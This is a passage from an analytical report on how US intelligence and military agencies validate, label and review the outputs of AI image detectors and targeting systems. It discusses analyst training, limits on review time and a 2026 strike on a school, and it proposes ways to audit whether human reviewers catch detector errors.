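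Outside testing can reveal errors that a developer overlooks or would prefer not to publish. For its Luno contract, Maxar is working with another company, Enabled Intelligence, to validate the models, which is better than having only the developers test them. But a supplier's partner is less free to report bad results than a tester who answers to the buyer, so NGA would still benefit from testing the detections on its own images.

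Labels such as NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" help readers of the finished product. Without such a label, a reader might take a detector's count of 20 aircraft and an analyst's report of 20 aircraft for two independent confirmations, even if the analyst had simply accepted the detector's flags.

Labeling reports as either machine-made or human-made leaves out most of what analysts now do. One analyst may glance at the model's flags, another may check each of them, and a third may also search the areas the model didn't flag. Their reports deserve different levels of confidence, particularly about whether they missed any aircraft. A label could include which of these the analyst did and which model version produced the flags.

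Novelly (2026) reports in *Want to join NGA?* that NGA is also giving its current staff new training and looking for recruits with AI skills. The interviews suggest some training needs that a general course on machine learning might not meet. The sailor on the carrier needed to know one default setting, and the colleagues who could no longer spot errors needed regular practice without the AI.

Even a well-trained analyst may have no official guidance on what to do with a score of 0.9. Pierson finds little doctrine on confidence scores, uncertainty or how to audit a decision that a person and a machine made together. Analysts remain personally responsible for their judgements, so they tend to check everything themselves. This can be sensible for an analyst, who may have to answer for accepting a false flag but loses little by spending an hour checking good ones. It can still be a poor choice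 for the agency. If an agency wants analysts to check less in conditions where a detector has proved reliable, it has to take responsibility for the resulting errors.

### Whether human review catches the errors

The carrier incident is a good argument for human review. The officer stopped the mistake by using independent evidence, not by studying the same data more carefully.

People also seem to want this protection. One interviewee had much more confidence in a targeting system because a person had to verify each target it nominated. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force official, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that the service should keep its uses of AI narrow enough for operators to have a good idea of what the answer should look like. They can then question a strange result. An analyst who knows an airfield well could question a count of its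 aircraft, but might struggle to question a ranked list of targets drawn from 179 feeds.

The first argument against relying on review is that reviewers may have too little time. If 20 people on 12-hour shifts did nothing but review targets, they would have about 14 minutes for each at 1,000 targets a day, and less than three at 5,000. The Air Force hopes eventually to hit 1,000 targets an hour, according to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an opinion piece that blames the pursuit of speed for errors by people and machines. At that rate, the same 20 people would have 72 seconds for each target, too little time to open an older image or call another unit.

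Manson's reporting suggests that this is already a problem. The US military says that commanders always make the final decision, but she told GZERO Media that the process leading up to it moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check. C4ISRNET reported that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 also warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate. People's tendency to check accurate models less, which was found in the laboratory, would make the problem worse, as would the loss of skill that Dorton's participants described.

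The deadliest known failure of the Iran war, a strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, shows another limit of review. The strike killed more than 170 people, most of them students. An investigation found the United States responsible, according to US officials cited by The New York Times. Critics of the wider campaign have blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths.

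The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises later findings by the Los Angeles Times that point to an ageing target database and a missed note that the building was a school. The database's replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office had reported problems with it in 2020. The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the bodies overseeing human review of lethal decisions lacked funding.

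These accounts do not show that an image detector made the mistake. A detector can correctly mark a building, and an analyst can correctly confirm it, without either establishing who is inside. To catch the mistake, reviewers would have had to check the note or a source outside the military's own records. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public maps, which could flag a school for a person to investigate. More AI could strengthen review in this case, provided someone had time to act on the warning.

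Without waiting for an investigation, an agency can check whether its reviewers are catching errors by comparing the detector's precision with the share of flags that analysts accept. If precision in current conditions is 60% and analysts accept 95 of every 100 flags, at least 35 of the accepted flags are wrong, and reviewers are catching at most 5 of the 40 false ones.
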